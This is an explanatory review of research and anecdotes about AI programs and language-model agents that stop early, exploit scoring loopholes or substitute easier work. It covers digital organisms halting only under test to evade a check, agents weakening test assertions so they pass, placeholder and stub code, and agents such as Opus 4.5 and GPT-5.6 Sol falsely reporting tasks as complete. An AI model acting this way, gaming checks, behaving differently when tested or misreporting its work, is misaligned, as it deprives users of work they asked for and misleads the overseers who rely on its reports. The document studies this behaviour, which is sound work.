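The clearest report of a program ending its own episode to stop losing points comes from a game that spread across Chinese social media. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of the translation newsletter ChinAI, summarizes a Chinese article about it. A wolf controlled by a neural network gained 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock, and lost 0.1 every second. The designers found that after 20,000 rounds of training, the wolf was getting worse at catching sheep and had learned to run into a rock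 and die.

A failed chase brings a larger penalty than the rock once it lasts more than ten seconds. A wolf that could reliably catch a sheep would score higher by chasing it, even if the chase took 109 seconds, so the rock was the better choice only for a wolf that hunted badly. One of the designers, who goes by the name Sdust, blamed too little training, and the wolf did learn to catch sheep when the team trained it for longer. Nothing in ChinAI's account suggests that they had to change the rewards.

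The evidence is limited, however. The story passed from a designer's video and a Chinese news article to an English summary, which omits the learning algorithm and the number of training runs. It also spread for reasons unrelated to its reliability. Many people online saw their own exhaustion from work in the wolf, and one compared the sheep to promotions and bonuses that never come.

In another case, a program ended games early to win them rather than to avoid losing. Lehman and colleagues describe a tournament in a 1997 university course on AI, where students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose move encoding let it choose extremely distant squares. It won many games by opening with such a move. The opponents' programs expanded their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which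 the rules counted as a forfeit.

In an experiment from the same collection, digital organisms (small self-copying programs) had to follow a trail of nutrients. They gained by covering more of the trail and lost by stepping off it, but they could not sense where it ended. The researchers expected the best organism to overshoot by one step and incur a small penalty. In one run, however, an organism evolved that counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end. It got a perfect score without detecting the end of the trail, so on a longer trail, a fixed count would presumably have made it stop too soon.

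### Lying low under test

Another group of digital organisms stopped copying themselves when an experimenter measured them. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. According to Lehman and colleagues, organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster and so copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to remove this advantage to study resistance to harmful mutations separately. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

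Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to halt when they received those inputs, so they appeared not to copy themselves. They passed the test and went back to copying quickly in the main population.

Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs, drawn in the same way as those in the main environment. That helped, but copying rates still rose because organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow during the test, and if it passed, it could still benefit from the tasks later. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along whole family lines and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

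Mutations that caused halting on the test inputs survived, while those that allowed fast copying there were eliminated, so no organism had to work out that it was being tested. The organisms resumed copying after the test, so halting did not end an episode. They resemble the paused Tetris game in that inactivity protected them from a bad outcome.

Two results from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it, show how a program can satisfy a badly written check by doing nothing. GenProg keeps the versions of a program that pass the most tests. In one project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, to prevent endless computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time and so never reached the limit. In another project, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg made the program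 always return an empty list, which earned full marks because it contains nothing out of order. Lehman and colleagues give no scores for the sleeping programs, so it is unclear how much sleeping helped them.

### What the reports can establish

These programs came from different methods. The Tetris player ran a new search ahead at each move, the Road Runner agent used reinforcement learning, and the Q\*bert agent and the digital organisms evolved. All of them found unintended ways to do well on the measure that selected their behavior, which is good evidence that the loopholes were in the objectives and the rules rather than in a quirk of one learning algorithm.

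Even a single run can show that such a loophole exists, provided that someone checked the score. Without that check, an observer may mistake incompetence for an exploit. In Seaquest, an underwater game that Chrabaszcz and colleagues also tested, most of their agents dived to the bottom, fired left and right, and soon died when their oxygen ran out. The agents failed to detect that oxygen was low, but a brief description could make this look like another program that had learned to kill itself. Diving and shooting scored much better than random play, and the researchers think evolution got stuck on that strategy.

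Attempts to stop the behavior provide stronger evidence. The Road Runner agent found a new way to die when the Blocker prevented the old one, and Ofria's organisms changed their strategy when the test changed. In both cases the payoff stayed the same, and they found another way to get it. Nobody reports a comparable experiment for the Tetris pause. An obvious one would be to remove the frame counters and music position from the program's objective.

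The reports give much less evidence of how common such behavior is. Lehman and colleagues put out a call for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and selected 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. They had first-hand accounts and checked the facts, which makes the individual stories more credible. But they chose the stories for being surprising, and no one knows how many uneventful runs there were. Some exploits are also missing because researchers often treat them as bugs, fix them and never publish them. Lehman and colleagues judge that selecting for the wrong thing is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people, but that estimate doesn't show how often it happens across all runs.

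The few available counts are weak evidence of how often these behaviors occur. Murphy's program paused in two of seven games, but it could pause readily only where the human's recording included the start button. Murphy later described the method as working on "dozens of games", but didn't say in the talk's abstract how often it paused. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained their main version of the Q\*bert agent three times, but don't say how many of those runs produced the cycle of deaths. After five hours of training, the three agents averaged about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100 points, so the same procedure could produce very different agents.

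Even after training, an agent's results could vary by chance. One Q\*bert network exploited another bug, in which the platforms blinked and the score climbed toward a million. The researchers ran it 30 times with slightly different openings, and it scored poorly in 22 of those runs. A video of one of the other eight would have shown that the bug existed, but would have made the agent seem more reliable at exploiting it than it was.

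## How often language-model agents stop early on benchmarks

Unlike the game reports, benchmarks can provide many runs of the same tasks under the same grader. But they don't give a single rate of early stopping, because each study measures something different. In one study, agents even kept working well after they had solved the problem.

### Calling finish with work still open

*BABA-Bench* comes closest to counting only stops where the agent could have done more. Each of its 47 cases simulates a piece of patient advocacy, such as getting a patient a new walker. The agent has 150 actions to find and contact insurers, clinics and suppliers. Fourteen models attempted each case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. Software checks whether every required outcome occurred. Before a case entered the benchmark, a separate check confirmed that the agent could reach all the required outcomes with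 its own tools.

Agents missed at least one required outcome in 1,053 runs. In 744 of these (71%), the agent called finish, and in 219 it reached the action limit. Some of the remaining 90 may have reached a separate limit of 300 model replies. In 97% of the early finishes, the agent had already performed at least one operation, which is an action that changes the case, such as placing an order.

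Forgetting probably doesn't explain the early stops, because after every action the harness shows the model an updated summary of the facts found so far, the documents held, the results of earlier actions and the number of actions left. The summary doesn't list the required outcomes, which the agent has to work out from its opening brief, and an agent can't easily notice that it lacks a fact it has never encountered. Of the 834 incomplete runs that stayed under the action limit, 330 lacked only information (a fact, document or status that the agent had never obtained), 146 lacked only operations or forms, and 358 lacked both.

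The models differ a good deal in how their incomplete runs ended:

| Model | Incomplete runs (of 141) | Runs that used all 150 actions | Incomplete runs with actions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26 | 8 | at least 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 48 | 23 | at least 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56 | 19 | at least 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 2 | at least 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79 | 2 | at least 77 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 67 | 47 | at least 20 |
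| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87 | 0 | 87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | 28 | at least 94 |
| Inkling | 130 | 76 | at least 54 |

Most figures in the last column are minimums, because some runs reached every outcome and still used all 150 actions. Muse Spark 1.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra left almost the same number of runs incomplete, but Muse Spark often ran out of actions and Terra hardly ever did.

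Most early finishes came without a false claim of completion. Reviewers who couldn't see the grades read the closing summaries and found 717 that clearly claimed the case was complete. Of these, 233 (32%) came from runs that had missed a required outcome. Such claims were correct 88% of the time for Claude Opus 5 and 30% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5. Even if all 233 false claims came from the 744 early finishes, about two-thirds of those finishes would have had no false claim. Many summaries listed some work as done and some as open. The reviewers' initial agreement was only moderate, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

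### Short runs and unanswered questions

*NL2Repo-Bench* counts a run as stopped early if the agent calls finish before turn 100, regardless of the state of the work. In each of the 104 tasks, the agent gets an empty folder and a specification for a Python library, averaging about 18,800 tokens, and has to write the whole library with no limit on turns. The original project's tests then grade the result. A Qwen3 "thinking" model, which reasons at length before acting, stopped early in 49.0% of tasks, GPT-5 in 13.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 in none.

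GPT-5 looks much worse when its other runs are counted. It never called `finish` in 84.5% of tasks, compared with 46.2% for the Qwen3 thinking model and 1.9% for Sonnet 4. This "non-finish" category includes both runs that hit a system timeout and runs in which the agent stopped to ask an absent user a question, such as whether to continue now that the basic structure was in place.

Timeouts probably account for few of GPT-5's cases. Its longest run took 165 turns, while most of the other models had runs of several hundred. If handing the job back counts as stopping, GPT-5's rate could be as high as 98%, slightly above the Qwen3 thinking model's 95%. (Both GPT-5 percentages fit a total of 97 tasks better than 104, so the count may leave out a few runs.)

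The paper calls early termination "overconfidence" and suggests that the thinking model concludes from its reasoning that its code works, so it skips the testing that would have shown otherwise. Some evidence supports this. The thinking model ran about 9 shell commands per task, compared with about 33 for the ordinary instruction-following version of Qwen3, and it never used the tool for tracking subtasks.

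But a shorter run will contain fewer commands regardless of why it ended, and the thinking model averaged 70 turns while the ordinary version averaged 213. The gap is much smaller relative to the amount of editing, with the thinking model making about 2.3 edits per command and the ordinary version about 1.9. Even this ratio is a rough measure of testing, because shell commands are also used for tasks such as moving files.

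The non-finish rate also fits poorly with the overconfidence explanation. A model that believes its work is complete should call finish, but in nearly half of its runs the thinking model never did. The study didn't measure confidence, which it could have done by asking the model, when it finished, how many tests it expected to pass. An agent that knew the library was incomplete and gave up would produce the same 49.0%. Overconfidence is a reasonable hypothesis, and the paper presents it as one, but the data don't favor it over giving up.

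### Completing a task and knowing it is complete

*Done, But Not Sure* does more to separate an agent's work from its judgment of that work. Its agents move through simulated houses to find objects, open them, switch them on or carry them somewhere. They see one first-person image per step and get no feedback on whether an action worked. To end an episode, an agent submits a report with a status such as success or fail, and software compares the status with the true state of the house. The paper tests twenty models on the same 1,000 episodes and examines ten of those models in detail.

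Two of the ten, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, each reached the goal in about 40% of episodes, but Doubao both reached it and reported correctly in 37.1% of all episodes, compared with 17.4% for InternVL. InternVL tended to keep going until it ran out of steps. It never submitted a report in half of the episodes where it had met the goal, and it claimed success in only 8% of those where it hadn't. Judged by the same two error rates, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward stopping. It failed to report a met goal in 6% of cases and claimed success in 87% of the episodes where the goal was unmet.

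The study also compares the thinking and ordinary versions of Qwen3-VL-32B. The thinking version missed far fewer completions (7% against 42%) but made more false claims of success (38% against 25%). It was readier to report success whether or not it had completed the task, rather than simply a worse judge of completion, which should have raised both error rates. This pattern fits overconfidence and a greater willingness to end the episode equally well.

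Sonnet 4 is also the model that never called finish before turn 100 on *NL2Repo-Bench*, so its readiness to stop can't be a fixed trait. One likely difference is the evidence available, since a coding agent can run its program and read the error message, while the household agent has to judge from an image whether a door has opened.

Across the study's ten models, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress, meaning it had not moved closer to its target, changed any object that mattered or met any other part of the goal. There are several reasons to think misjudgment explains this pattern at least as much as effort-saving does, even though an agent that reports immediately saves the most work.

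Reporting failure ends the episode just as fast as reporting success, so a wish to save effort could explain why the agent stopped but not why it claimed to have succeeded. An agent that had learned that graders reward claims of success would have a reason to make them, but that is a different motive. An agent that made no progress may also still have tried, because clicking on the wrong object or stepping into an obstacle uses up a turn and changes nothing. Without feedback, the agent may believe that the action worked. Stopping early also often saved little effort, because half of the task types allowed between 5 and 20 steps in total.

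The researchers also tested the effect of adding two signals after each action, one for being too far from an object and one for a blocked path. Neither signal revealed whether the goal had been met. With the signals, Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, and its average episode grew from 6.8 steps to 10.8. If Sonnet 4 had been ending episodes to avoid work, it would have had no reason to work longer after a signal that an action had failed. At least for Sonnet 4, many of the false reports seem to have come from a lack of feedback about failed actions.

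The same signals reduced GPT-5.4's false reports by only 3.6 points, and it still made them in about half of its episodes. Sonnet 4 did extra work, but its rate of correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9 points. According to the paper, its data can't distinguish between a model misjudging the situation and a habit of using the report to get out of the task. Habit seems the better explanation for GPT-5.4.

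### Stopping with a known flaw

When an agent stops after writing down what is wrong with its work, misjudgment is a poor explanation. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of 100 research tasks to eight combinations of model and harness. Each agent had to plan a study, carry it out, write it up and review its own report. An AI judge with access to the code and logs then sorted the failures in the 800 runs into 45 patterns.

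One of the patterns is called "premature termination", defined narrowly as giving up or raising an error at the first sign of trouble while running the experiment. It can't be very common, because it and two neighboring patterns together make up 11% of one group of failures, or roughly 390 of the 12,712 failures the judge recorded.

In the most common pattern, the agent found a severe flaw during its review and delivered the report without fixing it. The judge recorded this in 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%). If the agent still had enough time and tokens to fix the flaw, such a run is a clearer case of stopping early than many that fit the narrow definition.

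In one run, an agent compared a simple model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling load with a neural network, and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the network had learned so little that its forecasts were hardly better than guessing the average every time. The agent noticed this and called the headline finding "uninterpretable" in its own review. Retraining the network or adding a fairer comparison would have taken about one line of code, but the agent did neither and left the 22.4% figure in the abstract.

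Another agent kept working but gave up on a hard problem. Its score was its average improvement over a reference method on six problems. Four were already positive, but one, on flow through porous material, was at −12.1. The agent correctly identified that problem as the one dragging down the average, made one further attempt at it, and decided the data were too limited. It spent its remaining effort on a problem where it already beat the reference method, raising that result from +0.38 to +0.79. Moving the bad problem from −12.1 to −11.7 would have helped the average about as much. The agent seems to have preferred work that was going well. This wasn't reward hacking, since the choice probably lowered its score.

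The 82.5% figure warrants some caution. Every agent had to review its own report, and a model asked to do this will usually find something to criticize, so some of the flaws may be less severe than they sound. The judge agreed well with human experts overall, but Fei and colleagues are less certain about the group of patterns that includes this one than about the others. All runs also had fixed limits on time and tokens. The researchers did not compare failures with the budget remaining, and say they can't rule out that resource pressure contributed to premature termination.

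### Carrying on after the solution

In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) found that coding agents had the opposite problem of stopping too late. The researchers saved the code after every step of each run and later tested each distinct version with the benchmark's own tests, whose results the agents never saw. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real software bugs and feature requests.

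In successful runs by two open models, the median share of steps taken after the first passing version was 35% and 37% for Qwen3-Coder on two sets of tasks, and 60% and 54% for Laguna-XS.2. Two commercial models had similar figures, with 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna. The agent's first edit was already correct in 38% to 82% of the runs that ever reached a correct version, depending on the model and the tasks.

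Most of the extra work was checking. Running tests, writing new ones and building the project took up 48% to 63% of the steps after the first correct version, and reading files and reviewing changes took another 15% to 29%. An agent that can't see the official tests has good reason to check, so much of the lag is wasteful only in hindsight. But in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent later broke it and submitted something wrong.

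This conflicts with the other studies less than it seems to, because the lag figures cover only runs that ended with a correct solution. Qwen3-Coder solved 43.8% of the tasks in the main Python set, so more than half of its runs there are excluded from the median. The excluded runs include any that stopped before a correct version existed, which are the ones where an early stop would do harm. An agent could therefore spend a long time checking its correct solutions and still stop too early on the tasks it fails.

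The result counts against the idea that agents take every opportunity to end a run. On the main set, Qwen3-Coder's lag had a median of 16 steps, and 90% of the lags were no longer than 22. If the agent had the same chance of stopping at every step, a median of 16 would put that 90% mark at about 53 steps. The narrow spread looks more like a closing routine of fairly constant length, in which the agent seems to decide at some point that the fix is in place and then work through its checks. For these runs, the earlier model of an agent that reconsiders at fifty separate points is probably too simple.

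### Comparing the counts

| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *BABA-Bench* | Finish calls with a required outcome missing | 744 of 1,974 runs (38%) |
| *NL2Repo-Bench* | Finish calls before turn 100 | From none to 49.0% of tasks, depending on the model |
| *Done, But Not Sure* | Reports of success with the goal unmet | 5% to 65% of episodes, depending on the model |
| Fei and colleagues | Severe flaws found in self-review and left in place | 660 of 800 runs (82.5%) |
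| Cim and colleagues | Steps after the first correct version, in successful runs | Median of 35% to 60% in the main tests |

Whether an agent stopped early can depend on the definition used. Claude Sonnet 4 has no early stops on *NL2Repo-Bench* because it always worked for at least 100 turns before calling finish, which it did in 102 of the 104 tasks. But it passed every test in only five tasks. Under the *BABA-Bench* standard, which requires everything the task calls for to be in place, at least 97 of those 102 finishes would count as stopping with work unfinished. That standard is less suited to coding tasks, because a library can fail a test when a part is wrong rather than missing. Neither measure shows whether Sonnet 4 could have fixed the remaining failures by continuing.

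It is hard to tell from these studies whether newer models stop early less often. *BABA-Bench* provides the best evidence because it ran models of different ages on identical cases. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, left 26 of its 141 runs incomplete, while Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, left 122. However, Haiku is also a smaller model, and age alone explains little, since models released at the same time had different results. The three GPT-5.6 models came out together and left 56, 65 and 79 runs incomplete. Inkling came out in the same month as Opus 5 and left 130.

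Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, from August 2026, left 87 runs incomplete, compared with 100 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February. Neither model reached the action limit, so all of those incomplete runs ended with actions remaining. The newest models in these studies are Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, but Cim and colleagues measured how long they continued after finding a solution, not how often they quit before finding one. Newer models probably leave fewer tasks unfinished, but there is no good evidence yet that they behave differently when a task is too hard for them.

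### From counts to causes

An agent may have fewer early stops because it is more skilled, rather than more persistent. On *BABA-Bench*, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra averaged about the same number of actions per run (71 and 69), but Terra left two and a half times as many runs incomplete. An agent that always stopped after 70 actions would appear to stop early less often as it became more skilled, even though its stopping rule had not changed.

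The counts also provide little evidence about incentives, because any reward for stopping would have acted during training, and none of these studies changed how a model was trained. The agents may have stopped because training had rewarded short runs, because they misread the state of the work, or because closing messages tend to come at about that point in their training text, and the counts don't distinguish between these causes.

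In one experiment on *BABA-Bench*, the researchers gave two models a complete, verified route through each case and left the tools, action limit and grader unchanged. Incomplete runs fell from 87 to 4 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 67 to 3 for Muse Spark 1.2. Evidently both models will complete a long task when given the steps. This is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to stop as early as possible, and it is consistent with the large number of runs that lacked only a piece of information.

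But the route also made the work much shorter, because the agent no longer had to search. A typical route had 16 operations and the longest had 45, while Gemini 3.7 Flash had averaged 46 actions per run without a route. Even if it tended to quit after about 46 actions regardless of how much work was left, it could still have completed most of the routes.

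## Placeholder and simplified code in place of the hard part

An agent can stop at a sensible point, with every file in place and the project building without errors, and still have skipped the hardest part of the job. The log may show nothing unusual, and the omission becomes apparent only when someone compares the code with the request.

Yang and colleagues found many such gaps by inspecting the work behind agents' reports. Of the claims they judged unfaithful, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. In 110 of these, the agent overstated how complete the work was, and in 71 it promised behavior under a condition that the code didn't handle. One developer wanted a list of sessions to restore that excluded those already belonging to the main branch. The code returned early whenever the latest commit contained a checkpoint, so it skipped the search needed to find the sessions to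 exclude. In another case, 225 tests passed and the agent reported "Done", but it had pushed its work to a different branch from the one in the developer's pull request.

### Forms of substituted work

Suppose an agent is building an online shop. The most visible omission is a comment where code should be:

```python
def checkout(order):
    validate(order)
    # ... rest of the original function stays the same ...
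```

A human reader would know to keep the old lines, but a tool that saves this text as the new version deletes them.

A stub is code that stands in for a part nobody has really implemented. This one reports every item as available:

```python
def in_stock(item):
    return True
```

An agent can also invent data in place of a real source. Here the program silently falls back on made-up exchange rates whenever it can't fetch the real ones:

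```python
def exchange_rates():
    try:
        return fetch_rates()
    except ConnectionError:
        return {"EUR": 0.92, "GBP": 0.79}
```

Finally, an agent can solve an easier problem than the one it was set. If the shop needs the shortest delivery route through all its stops, this function returns a route, but usually not the shortest:

```python
def shortest_route(stops):
    return sorted(stops, key=distance_from_depot)
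```

A text search can find omission comments and some stubs. Invented data and simplified methods look like ordinary code and run without errors, so a reviewer has to know what the task required. (Code that works only on particular tests the agent already knows is a different fault.)

### "Lazy coding" in GPT-4 Turbo

Complaints about placeholder code became common in late 2023, when developers found that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo often wrote comments instead of code. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, a post from the makers of the AI coding tool Aider, gives "…add logic here…" as a typical example.

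According to Aider's notes on its newer benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo was typically lazy on only two or three of the 133 small Python exercises in Aider's existing tests. Those exercises had the most code and involved refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. Aider therefore built the newer benchmark from 89 Python refactoring tasks designed to provoke the behavior. GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% and wrote lazy comments on 12 tasks, so such comments could explain at most 12 of its roughly 71 failures.

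Aider then had the model write its edits as a unified diff, a standard listing of removed and added lines, instead of quoting one block of code to find and another to replace it with. Lazy coding fell to about a third of its earlier level.

These omissions depended heavily on the output format, and Aider reduced them by switching to unified diffs, without retraining the model. Inability explains them poorly, because a comment such as "…include original method body…" replaces code that the model had already been given and only needed to copy. Saving effort fits better, since the omissions appeared mainly where there was a lot of code to write. But a unified diff still requires every new line, so a fixed preference for short output should have persisted after the switch. Perhaps the model abbreviated because the old format resembled tutorials and chat answers, where people often shorten code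 for human readers.

### An easier problem in place of the one set

In *Terminal-World*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to work at the command line. They then read the largest model's failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks. In one task, the agent had a file of G-code, the instructions that move a machine such as a 3D printer, and had to work out what text the movements would produce. The correct answer was a hidden code. At its third step, the agent noticed a label in the file that read "Embossed text". It searched the file for the word "emboss" instead of decoding the movements, and at step 12 it reported that it had successfully extracted the text "Embossed text".

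Cheng and colleagues call this task substitution and suggest that the model sometimes takes such shortcuts when a task is complex. The geometry may well have been too hard for the model, since it solved only 31.5% of the benchmark's tasks on a first attempt. It may also have simply mistaken the label for the text itself.

A second case is harder to attribute to inability. The agent had to stop lines in a typeset document from running too wide, and could replace words only with synonyms from a supplied list. It substituted shorter words of its own, confirmed that no warnings remained, and finished by stating that it had used words from the list. It could easily have checked its replacements against the list. The study classifies this case as premature completion, but the agent had also replaced the task with an easier one that allowed any shorter word.

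Cheng and colleagues don't report how often either failure occurred, but their training method suggests where such endings could come from. The model learned by imitating 5,723 runs by another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and only about 2,300 of those runs had passed their tests. The team kept the failed runs because removing them lowered the scores of two smaller models in the series. Four AI judges read 300 of the failed runs and decided by majority that 68% had completed the task. Cheng and colleagues conclude that most steps in these runs were sound. Convincing endings may also have misled the judges. If so, the model was learning from runs that looked finished but weren't, and it could have learned to end its own runs this way without any reward for stopping.

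### Counting stubs and stand-ins

Like GPT-4 Turbo's omissions, some stubs can be counted by the comments that mark them. *Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026) measured them in code from four small open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The models wrote C++ from public requirements documents, including those for a web store and a police case-management system. For each section of a document, a model planned up to five functions and then wrote each one in a separate reply.

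A function counted as a stub if it was empty, did only something trivial such as printing a message or returning a constant, or contained wording such as "in a real implementation". More than a quarter of the 5,145 functions were stubs. Asking for secure, robust code made the models write much more about safety in their reasoning but did not clearly change the share of stubs.

The models probably left stubs mainly because they couldn't write the code. Each reply had to contain only one function, so there was no long job to cut short. Two rounds of repair based on compiler errors filled in many of the stubs, but more than 80% of the sections still either failed to compile or contained a stub. The set-up may also have contributed, because the models couldn't add libraries or store mutable data in global variables. A function meant to save a customer's record therefore had no obvious place to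 save it.

These models are far weaker than the ones most developers use, so the stub rate may not carry over to stronger agents. For those, the nearest evidence from real projects concerns mocks. A mock replaces another component during a test, so that testing a payment function, for example, doesn't charge a real card. If the mock behaves differently from the real component, the test can pass while the program is broken. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) examined the work of Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor in actively maintained GitHub repositories. Agents added mocks in 36% of their test commits, compared with 26% of other test commits. Mocks aren't faults in themselves, however, and the agents may have been testing code that needed more of them.

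### Tests that pass because they check less

In *Executable but Unfaithful*, Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied how well models write mocks. They removed the mocks, the replies programmed into them, and the checks on how the program used them from 165 test suites for Java and Python projects, then asked models to restore what was missing. A check might require that the program call a mocked bank service exactly twice. Standalone models answered once, while agents could run the tests and revise their work.

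Ning and colleagues tested DeepSeek-v4-pro on its own and in three agents. Being able to run the tests helped the agents a great deal in Java, where 71% to 89% of their tests passed, compared with 44% for the standalone model.

The researchers then inspected 660 suites they describe as executable for faults that passing tests had hidden. The most common problem in the standalone model's faulty suites was a missing or wrong programmed reply, found in 71% of those in Java and 69% of those in Python. The most common problem in the agents' faulty suites was a missing or weakened check, found in 67% of those in Java and 82% of those in Python.

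Ning and colleagues attribute the difference to repair driven by test results. When a check fails, an agent can correct it or loosen it, and the test passes either way. An overly strict check gets changed because it causes a failure, but a loose or missing check causes no failure and so goes unrepaired. Repeated repair can therefore weaken a test suite even if the agent has no general preference for weak checks.

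Claude Code, running the DeepSeek model, weakened a test in the Zipkin project. The original test required exactly two calls to a function. The agent wrote a check for one call, which failed, and then changed it to require at least one. The test passed but could no longer detect a third, unwanted call.

Neither inability nor saved effort explains this change well. The testing library normally reports the expected and actual number of calls, so the agent had probably just seen the right number, and requiring two calls would have taken no more code than requiring at least one. Many programmers avoid exact counts because harmless changes to a program can break them, which could be an innocent explanation, but the task here was to restore the original check.

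The failure shares are less reliable than they would be if they were based on 660 faulty suites. The number 660 equals the total number of attempts, 165 by each of four systems, and some of those never passed their tests. The published percentages also fit much smaller groups of faulty suites, with 7 in Java and 16 in Python for the standalone model, and 27 in Java and 65 in Python for the agents. The 71% figure is therefore probably five suites out of seven. A finished suite also doesn't show whether the agent removed a check during repair or never wrote it.

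A separate experiment supports the main finding in Python but not in Java. The researchers planted small faults in the programs, such as a repeated or missing call, and kept only those that the original suites caught. In Python, the standalone model's passing suites caught 97.5% of these faults and the agents' caught 70% to 90%. In Java, the standalone model's passing suites caught 69% and the agents' caught 60% to 71%. The Java comparison is less fair to the agents, because they passed many tasks that the standalone model failed, and those tasks were probably harder.

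Lack of time doesn't seem to be the cause. When Ning and colleagues doubled the time limit from five minutes to ten, more of the agents' suites passed, but their checks didn't match the originals any better.

### What separates the explanations

Each of the proposed reasons for leaving out the hard part predicts something different:

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Saving effort | The model omits long but easy code as well as hard code |
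| Inability | The model still fails when asked for the missing part alone |
| Reasonable first draft | The agent marks the gap and mentions it in its closing message |
| Expecting no check | Omissions cluster in unchecked parts, and become rarer when the agent expects an inspection |

The most useful thing to check is whether the agent disclosed the gap, because this shows whether it presented the work as a draft. It can do so in the code as well as in the closing message. If the shop's stock function contained `raise NotImplementedError`, the program would stop with an error at the gap, whereas `return True` lets it continue with a wrong answer. *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* (2026) describes a programming language, Bosque, that formalizes this idea with an explicit "hole", which marks code as incomplete so that a person or another agent can fill it in later. A stub marked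 this way is a normal way to divide up work.

GPT-4 Turbo's comments also showed what was missing, so the omissions were probably not meant to go unnoticed. However, a tool that applied the edits automatically couldn't use the comments as a warning.

A missing disclosure is harder to interpret, since an agent can only disclose a gap it knows about. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents reviewed files with planted defects. When a delegated review was incomplete, the agents failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. Some may not have known what their helpers had skipped, though they could have checked before reporting. Runs that overclaimed were 1.8 times as likely to miss a planted defect as runs that opened every file.

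The paper suggests two ways training might have produced this. Training may have rewarded models for appearing to finish tasks, so they learned to produce that appearance. Or the training tasks may have been so easy to finish that models always did the work they reported, in which case training would not have taught them the difference between doing the work and claiming it.

The record of a run sometimes shows what information the agent had when it wrote its final report. In *AgentSWE*, six final reports on newly built agents contradicted the record, and four of these vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. A careless last edit could explain this mismatch. Carelessness is a less likely explanation for Qwen3.6's report,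 which called its web-research agent complete and validated, with every citation resolving, one round after a judge had told the model that there were no matching citations.

Even a knowingly false report doesn't show that the agent left out the work because it expected no check. Reward can teach a model to write tests that are trivially easy to pass, as it did in Google DeepMind's MONA experiments, but these cases may have a simpler explanation. The typesetting agent got a warning count from its tools but no feedback on its choice of synonyms. The Zipkin agent saw whether the test passed, but not whether its check matched the original. Both agents satisfied the requirement they got feedback on and neglected the other. An agent could do that without any belief about who would inspect the result.

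An experimenter could distinguish between these two explanations by telling the typesetting agent that a reviewer will compare every replacement with the list, but not giving it a tool to make that comparison. If the agent then keeps to the list, its expectations about checking affect its behavior. If it keeps to the list only when a tool flags forbidden words, the missing feedback was the more likely cause.

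## Reports from agents in everyday use

People who use agents for their own work see longer and messier runs than most benchmarks include, and they know what they wanted the agent to do. But they seldom run the same task twice, the product can change from week to week, and those who write about it tend to be the ones with complaints.

Ryan Greenblatt has given the most detailed account, much of it in the Redwood Research essay that counts early stopping as a sign of misalignment. The account draws mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which Greenblatt often used on very large projects. In these projects, an orchestrator (a program that assigns tasks to many agent runs) kept the work going without human involvement.

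### Skipping the harder parts

On large tasks with loose specifications, Opus 4.5 "pretty consistently" left something undone and then claimed to have finished. Its closing messages listed what it had done, sometimes with checkmarks, and omitted or played down the gaps. The missing parts were usually harder for the model to get right and hard to check with a program. This pattern fits a model that couldn't do the hard parts, or was trained without checks on them, better than one that wanted to save effort.

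In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a codebase to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other things while it waits, and to make the program interruptible at various points. The agent wrote a sensible plan that included testing. It then added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program calling the old ones, built none of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. In its closing message, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt told it to remove the old versions, it did part of that job and again didn't mention the rest.

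The orchestrator doesn't fully explain these failures. Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 a small research project in the ordinary Claude Code set-up, reproducing a paper on the reversal curse (models that learn "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A"). Despite instructions to work autonomously and thoroughly, the agent often skipped substantial parts without saying so.

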